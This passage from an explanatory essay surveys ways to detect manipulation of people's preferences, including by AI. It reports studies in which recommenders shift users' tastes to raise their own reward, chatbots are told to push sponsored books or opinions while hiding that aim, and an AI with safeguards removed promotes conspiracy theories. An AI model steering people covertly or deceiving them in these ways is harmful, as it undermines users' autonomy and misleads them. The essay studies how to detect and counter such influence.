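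The researchers tested the method on simulated users because they couldn't have checked their estimates against real people's true preferences. They designed the simulation so that users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to satisfy. The table shows how much users valued what each recommender gave them, judged by three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
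|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans for the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans for the long term, with a penalty for unwanted shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender looks best if you ask its users, because it has moved them toward tastes it can satisfy, but it is the worst when judged by the preferences they would otherwise have had. The third recommender also had to satisfy users' initial and natural preferences. Users valued what it gave them about 30 percent less at the time, a reduction the researchers call slight.

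These figures rely on knowing exactly how the simulated users change. When the researchers used their model's estimates instead, the penalized recommender still did better, but the manipulative one looked much less harmful. It scored 2.05 by natural preferences rather than −1.09, which would have led a designer to conclude that users would have liked what they were getting. Real people would probably be harder to model, because their preferences also depend on what they believe about the world.

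*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a similar comparison to prevent manipulation rather than detect it. It calls part of the world delicate if its desired state is hard to specify and deliberate influence could easily harm it. A person's political beliefs may be an example. A path-specific objective rewards an AI for its effects on the world, except those it achieves by changing the delicate part. If *Z*(*a*) is the state of the delicate part after action *a*, and *ā* is some default action, the AI chooses *a* to maximize *U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*)) rather than *U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*)).

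In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1 point and the short way 10, but someone is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective scores its plans as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short way. Similarly, an assistant with this objective would gain nothing by talking the teacher out of missing her daughter, but could adapt if she stopped missing her for other reasons.

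The assistant might still change her by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective on a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in whatever they saw. The objective slowed the change in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing the recommender's accuracy, but preferences drifted even when a recommender chose articles at random. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. The researchers say this stability is hard to prove. Experiments alone can't measure these path-specific effects over several steps, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

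Both methods depend on which baseline is chosen. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a default policy that the designers trust, applying a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or holding it at its current value. These baselines can give very different answers, for example if the teacher's wish for the acquaintance to have the house has risen from 20 to 60 on a 100-point scale.

- Compared with where she started, it has risen by 40 points.
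- If it would have reached 25 had she never met him, his influence accounts for 35.
- If it would have reached 45 with an equally attentive friend who never mentioned the house, only 15 points are left to explain.

Data might help to estimate the 25 and the 45, but it can't determine which comparison to use. The last comparison seems closest to what people mean by manipulation, because it treats the effects of his company as fair and measures only the effect of what else he did.

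Estimates based on other people also fail if those people have been exposed to the same influence. If everyone uses the same AI model, no one's preferences show what people would otherwise have wanted. Researchers would need measurements from before the model's release, or from a group that had not used it.

### A process that people trust

Researchers can compare an AI's influence with a kind of influence that people generally accept, instead of estimating what someone would have thought. *DeliberationBench* uses deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. The organizers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts. Then they poll the same people again.

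The benchmark uses results from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. *DeliberationBench* lists all 65 proposals the polls covered, which range from repealing the estate tax to making chatbots as humanlike as possible.

In the experiment, 4,088 Americans talked to one of six AI models. About three quarters discussed a set of these proposals, and the rest chatted about travel. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion with the change in the original poll. The two were positively related for both the political proposals (*p* = 0.02) and those about chatbots (*p* = 0.01). The travel group showed no such relationship. So the models tended to move opinion in the same direction as deliberation had.

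The effects differed in one respect. Deliberation had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, but the AI conversations left it roughly unchanged. The researchers suggest that the models may have been more inclined than a fellow citizen with opposing views to tell people what they wanted to hear, though the researchers did not test this.

These results are mildly reassuring about the average influence of the six models. But the researchers asked the models to act as discussion partners, not to manipulate anyone, and the models all had similar effects, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benchmark would expose a manipulative model.

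The benchmark also can't show what happened to any one person. Suppose deliberation raises support for a proposal by 1 point on average. An AI that raises support by 6 points among half its users and lowers it by 4 among the rest has the same average effect. Even someone whose opinion moves exactly as far as it would have in a deliberative poll may have changed her mind because of a lie. The researchers accept that similar changes in opinion can have different causes, and they don't recommend training models to match the benchmark.

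For the teacher, the nearest equivalent to a deliberative poll might be a meeting about who should inherit her house, where she hears from her daughter, her sister and the acquaintance, with a lawyer present who has nothing to gain. If her wish stayed the same, she would at least have heard the other side. But after two years of visits, she might interpret everything her daughter said in light of what the acquaintance had told her. Whoever ran the meeting could also influence her, just as the experts who choose the briefing materials for a deliberative poll can influence its participants.

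### What the influencer did

Investigators can also set the teacher's values aside and look at how the acquaintance influenced her. Carroll and colleagues (2023) identify four components that appear in definitions of manipulation, each hard to measure.

An AI has an incentive to change someone if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and checking whether any path leads from the AI's actions, through the person's state of mind, to the AI's reward. But an AI may never act on such an incentive, and it can also manipulate people without one, for example because it learned to imitate manipulative text.

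Intent means the AI acts as if it were planning how its behavior will affect its objective. One possible check is to change the effects of its actions and see whether it adapts in a way that preserves its influence over the person.

Covertness is the degree to which the person doesn't know how the AI is trying to change her. Asking her is unreliable, because she may be wrong about what the AI is doing, and the question may make her suspicious. Harm means that she would have been better off if the AI had not acted. To establish harm, someone has to estimate what would have happened without the AI's action, which brings back the problem of choosing a baseline.

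Deception and isolation are easier to check. The assistant could find out whether the daughter ever spoke to a developer, whether the acquaintance told the teacher that he hoped to inherit, and why her sister's calls stopped getting through. The answers don't depend on how coherent her values are.

People often don't notice such influence. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,012 people each chose an e-book. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, but they told only one group, through a warning and "Sponsored" labels.

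| How people chose | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias |
|---|---|---|
| AI told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| AI also told to hide this aim | 40.7% | 14.6% |

When an ordinary search engine ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent of people chose one. The label and warning did not reliably help, since 55.5 percent of people shown them still chose a sponsored book.

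The researchers could detect the steering because they had picked the sponsored books at random, so without steering, people's choices shouldn't have depended on which books were sponsored. Armstrong's idea of checking whether a person's values depend on the AI's aims uses the same reasoning. But this method can detect steering only in groups. About 20 percent of people would have chosen a sponsored book by chance, so roughly a third of the 61 percent who chose one probably needed no persuasion, and the data don't show which people those were.

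Investigators can examine how a preference was formed only if they have evidence of the process. A company can keep records of everything its AI wrote and the instructions it had, but there is no transcript when an acquaintance influences someone in conversations over tea. Even a full transcript might reveal nothing wrong if the acquaintance told only the truth but chose carefully which truths to mention. If the acquaintance did lie, proving it wouldn't show that the lie caused the person's wish.

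### Telling the person how she was influenced

A fifth approach is to tell the teacher how her wish came about and see whether she keeps it. Christman uses a similar question in his later condition to define what makes a value her own, but her reaction could also be evidence.

People resist an AI more if they know what it is trying to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot instructed to change their opinion on a policy and hide that goal. The chatbot shifted opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 when people saw no label and by 13.1 when a label told them it was an AI, which nearly everyone already knew. When people also saw its instructions beforehand, it shifted opinions by 6.3 points.

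This doesn't mean that half of the original effect was manipulation. The chatbot argued with facts and evidence, and someone who knows its aim may discount good arguments as well as bad ones. People who saw the instructions reported more counterarguing. If the teacher became less sure of her wish after learning what the acquaintance wanted, that would be some evidence that he had manipulated her, but she might react the same way to an honest adviser with something to gain.

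Telling people afterward often has less effect. Salvi and colleagues offered participants $1 in place of their book, and about a third kept the book. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that the AI had tried to persuade. It fell just as much among people who had seen the labels from the start. But participants could only keep their book or take the dollar, so those who kept it might still have preferred a different book if they could have chosen again.

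*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) studied a chatbot that secretly adapted to people's physiological signals. Participants rated the chatbot as less persuasive after learning this, but the researchers found no corresponding difference in how their attitudes shifted. The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so the order may explain the lower ratings. Still, the teacher could similarly think less of the acquaintance's methods and still keep the wish.

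Correcting specific false claims seems to work better. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In their first experiment, an AI with most of its safeguards removed argued for the theory and raised belief in it by 13.6 points out of 100. The researchers then told these people that the AI had misled them, and an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below its starting level.

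However, the correction did not simply restore people's old opinions. Another group heard only arguments against their theory, and their belief fell to 12 points below its starting level. People who heard the false claims before the correction may therefore have kept some of the first AI's influence, although the two groups had different conversations. A correction can also persuade someone who was never manipulated. To use it as a test, researchers would have to compare a person's reaction with the reactions of people who reached the same view without being manipulated.

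A vague correction may do little. Researchers who deceive participants usually "debrief" them by explaining the deception at the end of the study. *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* (Clayton, Porter and colleagues, 2024) found that misinformation about COVID-19 raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points. Hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher among people who had a standard debriefing before answering than among those who had seen no misinformation.

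The researchers then tried a detailed fact-check and required people to affirm that they had seen false information. In two experiments, this improved the accuracy of people's beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale. But the researchers did not test whether the change was sincere or lasting, and people who have just affirmed that a claim is false may want their answers to match.

Other research suggests that debriefing can have lasting effects. In *Unringing the bell*, 52 percent of participants came to believe in an event that had never happened. The figure fell to 7 percent right after debriefing and was 8 percent three days later. *Debriefing works* found that belief in fake news stories was lower a week after a detailed debriefing, though some people still remembered events they no longer believed had happened.

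None of these studies involved years of influence or a change in someone's deepest values. Disclosure, like Christman's condition, could fail if the acquaintance has changed what the teacher objects to. The assistant also has to be sure that what it tells the teacher is true. If her sister invented a damaging story about the acquaintance, the teacher's change of heart would result from a new deception.

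### Combining the evidence

The five kinds of evidence need different things and fail in different ways.

| Evidence | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier record | A reliable record from before the influence | Whether a change came from learning or manipulation, and influence that prevented a change |
| Estimate of what she would have wanted | Data on how people change, and a suitable baseline | Influence that also affected the baseline |
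| Trusted process | A fair process that dealt with the same question | What happened to any one person |
| What the influencer did | Messages, instructions or witnesses | Selective truth-telling and undocumented influence |
| Disclosure | A true account of how the view arose | Influence that also changed what she objects to |

Different kinds of evidence can be much stronger together because they fail in different ways. In the earlier example, 370 people had changed their wills, and 100 of them were victims of manipulation. Suppose an investigator can prove that someone lied to 60 of those victims about their inheritance, and to 27 of the other 270 people. Of the 87 people with both a changed will and a proven lie, 60, or 69 percent, are victims. Someone with a changed will but no proven lie still has a 14 percent chance of being a victim, so a failed search for lies shouldn't clear the acquaintance.

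At least some of the evidence should come from someone other than the party under suspicion. If someone suspects the assistant of having changed the teacher's mind, they can't rely on its copy of her old wishes or its account of its conversations with her. Her old will is better evidence if her lawyer has kept it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr raise a similar problem with disclosures, which depend on what a chatbot's operator chooses to report, and argue that outsiders should be able to audit them.
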